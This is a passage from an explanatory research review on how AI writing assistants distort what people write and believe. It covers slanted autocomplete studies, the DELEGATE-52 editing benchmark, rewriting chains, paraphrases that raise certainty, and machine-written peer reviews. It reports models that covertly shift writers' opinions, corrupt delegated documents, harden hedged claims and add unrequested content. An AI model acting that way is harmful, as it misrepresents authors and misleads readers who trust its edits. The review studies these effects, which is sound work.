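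The suggestions shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation toward the model's side. The shift in the later survey was smaller but clear, with a *d* of 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Of the people who had used the favourable model, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

The model changed both the text and the writers' opinions, and it seems to have changed the text more. The two effect sizes aren't fully comparable, because a single survey question measures opinion noisily, and noise reduces *d*. Still, if some writers published arguments that went further than their own views, their posts misrepresented their opinions.

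Convenience explains some of the change in the text. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most, but the shift was still 0.34 standard deviations among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the suggestions. Most didn't notice the slant, and even when the suggestions opposed a participant's own view, only 30 per cent said they were unbalanced.

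Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating a view can make someone stick to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand. But the suggestions had also shifted these recollections, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, so they are an unreliable record of what participants originally thought.

Later experiments with 2,582 people found the same kind of influence on other issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), participants wrote short essays, some with slanted suggestions from an AI. One question was whether the death penalty should be illegal, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports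 that both the essays and the survey answers moved toward the model's position, and that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people's attitudes still shifted when they were warned.

The researchers deliberately gave the model a strong slant, so the results show how much influence a biased assistant can have, not how biased ordinary assistants are. The experiments also did not test editing, since the suggestions appeared while people were still deciding what to write. A model that corrects a finished essay has less opportunity to change the writer's mind, but it can still change the essay's meaning.

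A model can also change a text without arguing for anything. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States do culturally grounded writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and affected the content of their writing as well as the style. If an Indian writer's description of a festival becomes more Western, her view of the festival may not have changed. A survey of her opinions would then probably miss the effect, but her readers would get a less accurate picture of how she sees the festival.

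### What readers think of the sender

So far, the evidence comes from writers and from measurements of their texts. Readers may react differently, and their reactions depend partly on whether they suspect that a model was involved. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of this suspicion from the effect of actual use.

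In one trial, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. The app randomly assigned each person to receive short suggested replies or none. Nobody could tell whether their partner was offered suggestions or which messages used them. Afterwards, everyone rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used suggested replies.

People who suspected their partners of using more suggestions rated them as less cooperative and felt less close to them. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Because suspicion wasn't randomly assigned, the link doesn't show that it lowered the ratings. A cold or repetitive partner may get a low rating and also seem more like a machine.

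To estimate the effect of actually using suggested replies, Hohenstein and colleagues divided the effect of offering them by the resulting increase in use, as in the invented example above. They estimated that use made partners seem more cooperative and likeable. The estimate for cooperation is 15.66 points, but this is for a change from sending no suggested replies to sending only suggested replies. About 14 per cent of messages were suggested replies, and at that rate the effect is about 2.2 points. The estimate also assumes that seeing suggestions doesn't affect the messages people type themselves. If someone saw a friendly suggestion and typed something similar, the method would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the replies they clicked.

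A second experiment, with 291 pairs, varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations were more negative with negative suggestions than with positive ones (*d* = 0.35). Google's standard suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions. When the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, the groups hardly differed, so most of the change was in messages that people clicked rather than typed.

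*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, reports a similar split in other research. People tend to see a message as less sincere if they believe that AI helped write it, apparently because they think the sender avoided the effort. In a test of distortion, readers therefore shouldn't know which version a model edited. To study suspicion as well, researchers can tell a random half of each version's readers that a model helped with the text, which separates the effect of the edits from the effect of being told about AI help.

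### Do readers recover what the author meant?

Readers can form a friendlier impression of the sender and still misunderstand the message. The strongest test of a change in meaning compares what readers take from a text with what its author meant, so researchers need a record of the author's intention.

Before writing, each author states her main claim in one sentence and rates her confidence in it from 0 to 100. She then writes the text, and a model edits it for grammar only. Each reader is randomly assigned the original or the edited text and isn't told which it is. The reader states the author's main claim and estimates how confident the author is in it. People who don't know which version the reader saw then judge whether the reader's statement of the claim matches the author's.

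Let *a* be the author's recorded confidence, *r*(*x*) the readers' average estimate from the original and *r*(*y*) their average estimate from the edited text. Then

shift in the reader's impression = *r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)

change in error = |*r*(*y*) − *a*| − |*r*(*x*) − *a*|

Suppose an author is 60 per cent confident that her town should ban cars from its centre. Readers of her original text put her confidence at 65 per cent, and readers of the edited text put it at 80. Editing has shifted the readers' estimate by 15 points and raised its error from 5 points to 20. Another author is also 60 per cent confident, but she writes timidly and readers put her confidence at 40. If editing raises their estimate to 55, the shift is again 15 points, but the error falls from 20 points to 5.

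A count of hedging words might treat these two edits as identical. Only the recorded intention shows that the first misrepresents its author's view and the second makes its author's view clearer. Comparing the edited text with the original is just as important, because readers misjudge unedited writing too. Authors and readers may also use the confidence scale differently, which affects the errors but largely cancels out of the shift.

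If the author writes with the model's help from the start, she should record her confidence again afterwards. Here are three possible results for an author who begins at 60:

| Author's confidence afterwards | Readers' estimate | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | The text overstates her view |
| 80 | 80 | Her view changed, and the text expresses the new one |
| 80 | 60 | Her view changed, but the text still expresses the old one |

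In this version of the study, some authors must write without a model, because writing an essay can change a person's confidence by itself.

Asking authors for their opinions in advance could also bias the results here. An author who has just written down "60" may resist suggestions that she would otherwise have accepted, so the trial would underestimate the model's influence. Researchers could reduce this effect by collecting the answers several days earlier, among questions on other topics. The problem is much smaller when a model only edits a finished text, because any effect of stating a view on the author's writing is the same in the original and the edited version.

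The researchers should also test two other versions, one edited by a person under the same instruction and one in which the author has checked and repaired the model's edit. If readers misjudge the model's raw edit but not the repaired one, authors are catching the changes that mislead readers. If readers misjudge both, authors are approving texts that misrepresent them.

In such a study, having many texts matters more than having many readers for each one. Suppose the true shift varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual readers' estimates of one text have a standard deviation of 20. With 60 texts by different authors and 10 readers for each version, the standard error of the average shift is √((10² + 2 × 20²/10) / 60), or about 1.7 points. Tripling the number of readers per version lowers it only to about 1.5. Doubling the number of texts instead lowers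 it to about 1.2 and requires fewer readers in total than tripling the readers per version.

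## Round trips and repeated rewriting

In a round trip, the researcher tells a model to make an edit, tells it in a new session to undo the edit, and compares the result with the source text. A model that did both steps perfectly would return the source, so the source serves as the correct answer. This saves the time and money of asking authors what they meant or paying editors for reference edits.

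If *x* is the source text, *t* the text after the forward edit and *z* the text after the backward edit, then

score = sim(*x*, *z*)

where sim is a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two texts have the same content. For example, the forward instruction might be to split a club's ledger into one file per type of expense, and the backward instruction to merge the files again in date order. If a payment is missing from *z*, the model lost it somewhere on the way. Nobody has to prepare a correct set of files for comparison. And because a perfect round trip ends where it began, researchers can join many of them into a long series.

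### DELEGATE-52

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used round trips to test whether people can safely hand long editing jobs to language models. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, 5 to 10 reversible editing tasks, and distractor files on the same topic that are irrelevant to the tasks. Nineteen models each made ten round trips per environment, or 20 edits ("interactions" in the paper).

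For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for the programs. When GPT-5.4 judged the similarity of the documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, and only 0.47 for documents of similar length. Embeddings and model judges tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked like the originals, which fits what Frias found with reversed instructions. But the programs mostly ignore wording, so in tests of editing the benchmark can measure damage to content but is of little use for measuring changes in voice.

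These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The first three, all frontier models in early 2026, corrupted 25 per cent of the content on average, compared with 50 per cent for all 19 models. Results varied a lot between domains. Seventeen models kept Python code practically intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, documents that read like ordinary prose were corrupted more than repetitive, structured ones. Newer models may well do better, since only 16 months separate the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table.

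GPT-5.4 scored lower on longer documents. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process), it scored 97 after two edits and 91 after twenty. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 90 after two edits and 60 after twenty. Removing the distractor files raised its score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after twenty, so a test that stopped at two edits would have missed nearly all of the harm from those files. Giving the model tools for handling files and running code lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3.

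Laban and colleagues say in their introduction that performance after two interactions does not predict performance after twenty. In their results section they write "not always", which is closer to the data. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions and were 16 points apart after twenty. But across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.97. A short test therefore ranks the models well, but it is much worse at predicting how much they will lose. If Kimi K2.5 had kept 91.1 per cent of the document on every round trip, as it did on the first, it would have finished at 39, not 64.

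The researchers later clarified their claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of long jobs with little human checking. It doesn't measure a model's overall capability, its success at the tasks or the outcomes for users. They also say that their tool setup was simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and software built for the domain. That is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of such systems.

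### Why the average loss per step is misleading

If a document lost the same share *r* of its content at each of 20 steps and ended with 75 per cent, then

(1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.75, so *r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

The loss averaged 1.4 per cent per edit, but it was spread very unevenly. Laban and colleagues call a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures caused more than 80 per cent of the total loss for every model.

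With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38 per cent of the runs had at least one critical failure within 20 edits. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 19.2 points, or about 50 points per affected run. Smaller errors lowered the average by only about 3 points. Most documents therefore had little damage, a minority lost around half their score, and hardly any lost the average amount.

This matters to someone who stops checking because the first few edits were nearly perfect. Even when the average loss is only 1.4 per cent, the next edit may destroy a third of the document. A study of this kind should therefore report how many documents suffered a large loss, as well as the mean loss.

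### What a round trip can miss

A model can score well with a poor forward edit if that edit is easy to reverse. If it returned the ledger unsplit, there would be nothing to merge and the score would be perfect. To check for such shortcuts, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. The models attempted at least part of the task in 94 per cent of the edits, but only part of it in 17 per cent. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the published scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

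Many everyday edits have no inverse. Once a model has fixed the grammar of an essay, an instruction to put the errors back doesn't specify which errors. For this reason, Laban and colleagues left out open-ended requests, such as making a recipe more appealing. For some other edits, they had the model keep a record, such as a file with the original order of the sections. This might also work for grammar if the model listed each correction and then undid only those. Any remaining difference from the source would be an unlisted change or a mistake in undoing the listed ones.

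The backward step can also hide an error. People have long used back-translation to check translations into languages they can't read, and the same problem arises there. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back into English as the original phrase.

Oksanen then planted errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages to test whether back-translation would reveal them. The errors included changed numbers, removed negations and "must" weakened to "should". A small language model translated the altered texts back into English. After the model was trained on other manuals by the same manufacturer, many errors that had been visible in its earlier back-translations no longer showed, most of all the weakened obligations, even though its scores for translation quality rose. Such manuals reuse a lot of text, so the trained model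 had probably learned the usual English sentence and produced it even when the altered translation meant something different.

A second model, trained to compare the English text and the translation directly, found most of the planted errors. However, it did poorly on units, and most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false.

Results for back-translation are more encouraging in studies of general translation systems. In one that Oksanen reviews, it helped physicians catch critical errors in high-risk medication instructions more often than an automatic quality estimate did. In another, it helped English speakers decide whether a Spanish translation was fit to share. But in a study with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations.

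A language model has learned how arguments about self-driving cars usually go, much as Oksanen's model had learned how manuals usually go. If its forward edit swapped "benefits" and "drawbacks", its backward edit might restore the conventional order, and the test would then give a perfect score. In ordinary use there is no backward edit, so the author would get an essay with the two words swapped.

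### Corruption and distortion

The scores in DELEGATE-52 measure distance and ignore direction, so an amount that rises from 200 to 800 and one that falls from 800 to 200 both count as losses. Laban and colleagues do separate missing content from content that is present but wrong. Missing content explained only about a quarter of the damage for the two Claude models, but about 70 per cent for the weakest models. A steady tendency to drop material is a kind of direction. For the wrong content, nobody has reported whether altered figures tend to go up, or whether "must" becomes "should" more often than the reverse.

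Until someone counts this, the 25 per cent is evidence that models were unreliable editors, not that they distorted the documents.

### The telephone game

A researcher can also skip the backward step and have a model rewrite its own output repeatedly. Researchers have done this in several studies and compare it to the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

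Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They split each result into individual facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check these against the original. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated this text through Thai. In the tenth version, a bus was fined $50,000. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

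Translation chains through French, German and Dutch kept the facts much better than chains through Thai. The worst chains went through four languages on each pass and used two models. In these chains, about 5 per cent of the facts survived ten passes and 4 per cent survived a hundred, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten passes.

When the models only rephrased news articles in English and were told to keep the full meaning, facts also disappeared, though more steadily. In the translation chains, a temperature near zero limited the loss to the first two passes, and stricter prompts also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates probably don't apply to current commercial models. The lorry became a bus through a chain of accidents, which doesn't suggest a tendency that would show up in other texts.

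### How a small pull accumulates

Chains are more useful for testing distortion when the model has a slight but regular preference. The line *y* = *a* + *b* · *x*, used earlier for a single pass, shows what happens if the same pull acts each time. After *n* passes,

*x*ₙ = *c* + *b*ⁿ · (*x*₀ − *c*), with *c* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9, the fixed point *c* is 3 contractions per 100 words. Each pass moves a text only a tenth of the remaining distance toward it.

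| Passes | Chatty text | Formal text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 2.10 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.41 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 0.36 |

The first pass changes the chatty text by 0.2 contractions per 100 words, which is less than one contraction in a typical email. After 20 passes, nearly 90% of the difference between the two writers is gone.

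If each pass instead adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no pull toward a fixed point, the average over many chains stays at the starting value, but the chains spread apart. Their standard deviation after *n* passes is 0.2 × √*n*, or 0.89 after 20 and 2.0 after 100. If the pull and the random changes act together, the standard deviation levels off at 0.2 / √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.46, around the fixed point.

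A researcher can distinguish a pull toward a fixed point from random drift by running several chains from each source text, with some sources above the suspected fixed point and some below. If there is a pull, the average for each source's chains moves toward the averages for sources on the other side. If there is only drift, the averages stay where they started, even when individual chains move far from the source. One chain per text isn't enough to distinguish the two, for the same reason that one edit per text isn't enough to distinguish a tendency from re-run noise.

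### Measuring the pull

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) fitted such a line to chains of 50 passes. Six models, the newest of them GPT-4o-mini, started from 20 human texts and ran five chains for each. In each chain, the model was told either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Programs scored the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of each version.

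The researchers regressed the final value on the initial one. They call the fixed point an attractor and define its strength as 1 minus the slope. Because the slope covers the whole chain, this strength overstates the effect of each pass. If the slope for each pass, *b*, is 0.99, the slope over 50 passes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The strength is then 0.39, although a single pass moves a text only 1 per cent of the way to the attractor.

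Looser instructions gave stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to nearly zero. When a model makes a furious letter of complaint polite, the letter loses some of its author's stance as well as her voice. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

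Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because measurement noise also gives a slope below 1. The differences between tasks are more convincing, because all three tasks started from the same texts with the same initial scores.

### Chains that go round in circles

Some chains never settle on one text. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they soon repeated themselves. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" until the end. With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

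*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that repeated paraphrasing tends to end in stable cycles, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that the text often ends up alternating between two versions. In such a cycle, the text changes on every pass but gets no further from the original. Adding up the changes between passes would wrongly suggest a large accumulated effect, so researchers need to compare each version with the original.

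Repeating one task also did less damage than varying the tasks in DELEGATE-52. GPT-5.4 scored 87 after making the same round trip ten times, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. A writer who asks for "a bit more polish" five times may therefore see less damage than one who asks for five different changes, though nobody has tested this on essays or emails.

### Rising certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of change that accumulates in one direction. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model, gpt-5.4-mini, then compared each paraphrase with its source, with neither labeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain. It did this once in each order. Its choices correlated better with the consensus of human raters (0.47) than a typical rater's did (0.34), although the raters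 agreed only modestly with one another.

After one pass, between 38 and 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases differed in certainty from their sources, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Raising certainty is a distortion because a paraphrase should change the wording without making the claim firmer.

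With the radiology sentences, the effect grew over repeated passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of them more certain after one pass and 40 per cent after five. If each pass had affected 20 per cent of the remaining sentences, the total would have been 67 per cent, so each later pass had a smaller effect, on average, than the first. In the scientific texts, most of the shift came on the first pass. Prompts that asked for more care reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

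The sample may exaggerate the upward trend because Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge or a similar marker. A flat statement can hardly become more certain, but a hedged one can, so even a model that added and removed hedges at random would raise certainty more often in a sample with many hedged sentences. Reporting hedged and unhedged sentences separately, with enough of each, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

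Texts also change in regular directions when people edit them in a chain. In an experiment in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026), participants took turns editing a news article to make it read less like a model's work. The vocabulary became steadily less varied along the chain, but sentence complexity did not change systematically. This task was very different from paraphrasing, so the results can't serve as a baseline for the model chains.

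## Evidence from published writing

Even in the randomised trials, researchers set the task. Published writing reflects how people use models for their own purposes, including which texts they use them for.

Published writing is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, because researchers seldom have the source text and nobody assigned model use at random. If writing changes after people start using models, there are at least three possible explanations. The models may distort what people write, the people who use models may have written differently anyway (selection), or people may have picked up the models' style and now write that way unaided (imitation).

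### A break in the trend

Besides their rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues tracked three collections of writing from January 2018. They used 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv. The news articles run to November 2023 and the others to November 2024. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied on the five measures of complexity from their experiment, because this variance should fall if styles were converging.

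To test whether ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 made a difference, they fitted a line that could break at that date:

variance = *a* + *b*₁ × time + *b*₂ × (0 before the launch, 1 after) + *b*₃ × time since the launch

Here *b*₁ is the trend before the launch, *b*₂ is the jump at the launch, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The model also lets an unusual month affect the next one, because otherwise a run of similar months would look like stronger evidence than it is.

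| Collection | Earlier trend | Jump at launch | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |
| Local news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |

Sourati and colleagues say they measured time in months, but the numbers make more sense if the unit is days. A change in trend of −0.0021 a month would add up to only −0.05 over 24 months, which could hardly be significant when a jump of 0.42 is not. At −0.0021 a day, the change adds up to about −1.5 over 730 days, apparently in standard deviations of the monthly series.

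In all three collections, the trend turned downward, or further downward, after the launch, though the evidence for local news is borderline (*p* = 0.049). The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018. After the launch, their variance fell by 0.0022 per unit of time, and over a third of that decline continued the earlier trend.

Only local news dropped suddenly, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused it, because few reporters can have been using it in its first weeks. A change in how Patch gathered or edited its articles would be a more likely explanation, though the paper doesn't mention one.

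The method also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. Rerunning the analysis with false launch dates, such as November 2020, would show how often similar breaks appear without ChatGPT. It would also help to check the lengths of the texts, since more uniform lengths could lower the variance here, as in the rewriting experiment.

### Does model use predict the decline?

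Sourati and colleagues then estimated the monthly share of machine-written texts with Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They used a Granger test to check whether adding past values of this share improves a forecast of the variance based on the variance's own past values. A significant result means that one series helps to predict the other, but it doesn't establish a cause.

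The test was significant for the abstracts (*p* = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (*p* = 0.002), but not for local news (*p* = 0.114). A version of the test that allowed for curved relationships gave the same pattern.

The results for Reddit and local news are fragile. Each forecast used the previous 20 months of both series, so the researchers had to estimate 41 numbers from only 62 usable months for Reddit and 49 for local news. With so little data, the test could easily have missed a real relationship in local news. For Reddit, 38 of the 62 months came before ChatGPT's launch, when few people had a model that could write a story, so most of the texts flagged in those months must have been false alarms.

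Sourati and colleagues suggest that the 20-month lag reflects slower adoption on Reddit, but 20 months is the length of the history used in the forecast, not a measured delay. The test for the abstracts used five months of history and is more trustworthy.

### Two reviews of the same paper

Peer reviews allow a closer comparison because several people assess the same paper. The figure of 21 per cent given earlier for the ICLR 2026 conference comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published on the website of Pangram, the company that makes the detector. The detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully machine-written.

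Abdulhai and colleagues used these labels to select about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as human and one classed as machine-written. They state in their abstract that the machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. In their results section, however, they report averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale goes up in steps of two, so a gap of 0.30 would result if 15 in 100 reviewers chose the next score up. The smaller figure is the better one to use because the paper reports the averages behind it.

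The researchers also had gpt-4o pick up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. Converted to shares of reviews, some of the results are:

| Point raised in the review | Classed as human | Classed as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Impact, as a strength | 3.2% | 2.5% |
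| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Comparison with other methods, as a weakness | 26% | 21% |
| Computational efficiency, as a weakness | 7% | 11% |

The machine-written reviews mention clarity much less, perhaps because a model has little trouble reading a badly written paper. They also give somewhat less attention to the significance of the research, counting relevance and impact together. But the limit of three points per list may exaggerate these gaps. Emi found that machine-written reviews were longer, so they may mention clarity as a fourth or fifth point that the count leaves out.

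The last two rows of the table conflict with a controlled study. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three companies reviewed ICLR papers under identical instructions. They complained more than the human reviewers about missing comparisons and less about computing costs. The table shows the opposite in both cases. What a machine-written review emphasises may therefore depend on the model, the prompt or the way researchers sort the comments.

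### What pairing controls for

Because both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, differences in quality, topic or authorship between papers can't explain the gap. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, show that comparisons across papers can mislead. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, model-assisted reviews scored papers written without much help from a model 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism toward machine-written text disappeared after the researchers controlled for paper quality, because model-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general and more of the model-assisted papers were weak.

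Pairing doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Those who use a model may be less experienced, more hurried or kinder. If they would have given an average of 4.43 anyway, the model didn't change the scores. Emi argues that if reviewers used models only to word their own opinions, reviews written with and without a model would have the same average score, so the higher scores show that reviewers are leaving the judgement to the model. This follows only if the people who use models would otherwise score papers like everyone else.

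Controlled studies make it more plausible that models may account for some of the gap of 0.30, but these studies can't show how much. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models scored ICLR 2026 papers far higher than human reviewers did. Sharma and colleagues found that fully generated reviews barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, and that people helped by a model were less lenient than a model working alone.

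Even then, the model might not have distorted the reviewer's opinion. If she found a paper confusing and the model's text left that out, the review misrepresents her. But if she never read the paper, she had no opinion to distort, and her fault was delegating the judgement.

Conference organisers could compare reviews that the same person wrote with and without a model, but reviewers may use a model mostly for papers they find dull or difficult. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes one at ICLR that offered reviewers a model's feedback on 20,000 reviews. After receiving feedback, 27 per cent of the reviewers revised their text, and the revised reviews became 80 words longer. The trial tested feedback rather than drafting, but a conference could test drafting similarly.

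### Errors in detecting machine-written text

ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a model and take responsibility for its output. Many reviews probably mix human and machine writing, which detectors handle badly. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models produce versions with different amounts of machine help. The table shows how often two detectors classed each kind as machine-written.

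| How the review was made | Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 14.1% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 21.6% |

Pangram identifies fully generated reviews well, but it puts nearly all the expanded reviews in the same class, although a person made the judgements in them. Abdulhai and colleagues' machine-written group may therefore include many reviews with human opinions. Polished reviews are a smaller problem for that group, because Pangram labelled only 3.1 per cent of them as fully generated. Even if a third of all reviews were polished, those errors would make up about 1 per cent of all reviews, compared with the 21 per cent that Pangram flagged. Pangram classed about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human,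 so the human group probably contains machine-edited text.

Binoculars missed most of the generated reviews and almost all the polished ones. Saha and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so Sourati and colleagues may have caught more. Even so, their monthly share probably leaves out most light editing, which is a common use of language models. In usage data that Saha and colleagues cite, nearly two-thirds of writing-related exchanges with ChatGPT involved changing text the user had supplied.

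While preparing the polished reviews, Saha and colleagues also found that models told to improve grammar and clarity sometimes changed a review's meaning by adding content. They did this more often when the prompt included the paper, set a word limit above the draft's length or lacked an explicit instruction to preserve the content.

An invented example shows how detection errors affect a comparison of scores. Suppose models wrote 200 of 1,000 reviews, with an average score of 5.0, and people wrote the other 800, with an average of 4.0. A detector correctly flags 140 of the model-written reviews and wrongly flags 40 of the human-written ones.

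| Detector's label | Model-written | Human-written | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 140 | 40 | 4.78 |
| Human | 60 | 760 | 4.07 |

The true gap is 1.0, but the measured gap is only 0.71, because each group contains some reviews that belong in the other. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores,

measured gap = true gap × (share of "machine" labels that are correct + share of "human" labels that are correct − 1)

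Here that is 1.0 × (0.778 + 0.927 − 1), or about 0.71.

If the detector's errors are related to the scores, they can produce a gap where none exists, even when reviews are paired by paper. Suppose that model-written and human reviews both average 4.0, but the 40 wrongly flagged human reviews are bland and positive and average 6.0. If the model-written reviews that the detector misses also average 4.0, the "machine" group averages 4.44 and the "human" group 3.90. The measured gap is then 0.54, although the true gap is zero.

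### Changes in vocabulary

Researchers can estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection from its word frequencies, without labelling individual texts. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of model sentences. If it appears in 1.4 per cent of a collection's sentences, about a tenth of the sentences came from a model, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Using many words makes the estimate much more precise.

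In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues used this approach on reviews from four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that models had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the text. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to later conferences and found that 27 per cent of ICLR 2025 reviews contained a substantial amount of model-like text, almost double the share a year earlier.

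These figures show how far the models' vocabulary has spread, which is a change in the community's voice, but not whether any reviewer's meaning changed. They are also reliable only if people don't adopt the models' words themselves, because the estimate rises even when reviewers who never use a model start to write like one. This is a real possibility, since Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that found people adopting such patterns even in speech. Sourati and colleagues also suggest that imitation may have contributed to the convergence in local news.

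### Distortion, selection or imitation

The fall in variance agrees with the rewriting experiments, in which models usually made texts more alike on the same measures, and the higher scores in machine-written reviews agree with the controlled studies of reviewing. This agreement makes distortion more plausible, but selection and imitation could produce similar patterns, so it doesn't show how much of the change distortion explains.

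Following the same authors over time would help to separate the three. If only one explanation were true, a researcher should find the following:

| Comparison | Distortion | Selection | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author's texts with and without a model, in the same year | Different | Alike | Alike |
| One author's unaided texts before and after ChatGPT | Alike | Alike | Different |

The texts would need to be of the same kind, since a person may use a model for reports but not for letters. The researcher would also need reliable records of when each author used a model, because a detector could flag an author who had only imitated a model's style. Saved drafts would be better still, because the researcher could measure the shift directly by comparing the versions from just before and just after the model's edit. An experiment allows the same comparison, but here the instruction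 would be one the author actually gave.

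## How to read the size of an effect

Studies of distortion report results as Cohen's *d*, percentages, cosines and classifier scores. To judge whether any of these numbers is large, a reader needs to know what the researchers divided by, where the scale starts, and how much change would matter to a person.

### Two versions of Cohen's d

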